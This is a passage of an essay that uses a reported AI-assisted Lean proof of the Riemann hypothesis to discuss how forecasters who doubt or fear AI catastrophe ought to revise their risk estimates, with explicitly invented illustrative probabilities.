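The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. Williams (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed all the steps the next day with several checking programs. Yates (*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026) explained that people still have to make sure the theorem in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news (*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026), the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain the language and its main library, endorsed the proof of the classical conjecture on 21 November.

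Hardly anyone could check such a proof directly, by going through the steps herself. Mathematicians accept it because they trust the checking programs. Their trust does not depend on where they studied or what they think of Anthropic, so it is more independent of their background than most direct checks are.

The event happened before 2040, so the experts' 60% was not in itself a mistake, though they may have been wrong about the timing. An expert who thought the chance was the same every year for fifteen years would have put it at about 6% a year, and she should now think that AI is advancing in mathematics faster than she had supposed. She should allow for Alpöge's part in the work, since he guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even so, if her circle had taught her that AI only repeats what people have already written, the proof is strong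 evidence against that view.

Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a doubter can concede about the mathematics while still answering no. Suppose she thought there was a 20% chance that AI would far surpass people at everything by 2100, and a 0.5% chance of catastrophe if it did. Leaving other routes aside, her estimate of the risk was

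0.2 × 0.005 = 0.1%.

If the proof persuades her to raise the 20% to 90%, her estimate becomes 0.45%. Even if she were certain about AI's abilities, it would be only 0.5%. A believer who gives the same 90%, but thinks such AI would have a one-in-four chance of causing a catastrophe, arrives at 22.5%. More proofs will not bring their estimates together, because they now disagree only about what very capable AI would do.

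The doubter might still have reason to change her 0.5%. More capable AI may be harder to contain, in which case evidence about its abilities is also some evidence about the danger. Her reason to change the figure also depends on how she arrived at it. If she got it from the rule that the world changes slowly, her surprises about AI and mathematics are independent evidence, in Vavova's sense, that the rule is mistaken, at least where AI is concerned. But if she got it by thinking about how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, as many of the doubters in the joint study did, a proof about prime numbers gives her much less reason to change it.

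Believers have to ask a similar question about their successes. Someone who expected rapid progress because the trends were steep has learned that the trends were a good guide, but not that her long argument about what an advanced AI would want is one too. Events have also corrected some believers. The three who lowered their estimates in 2023 had expected less from governments and the public than they saw that spring. On this point the evidence favoured the doubters, who had argued all along that people would react to a growing threat.

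People on either side can make later events more useful by saying beforehand what would change their minds. In the joint study, the median doubter put the risk at 0.1% but said it would rise to 1% if METR or a similar group found the dangerous abilities by 2030. A doubter who has written this down will find it harder to explain away such a finding. But the researchers warn that people may predict their own reactions badly. Believers often said that particular policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet several later lowered them when governments began to take notice.
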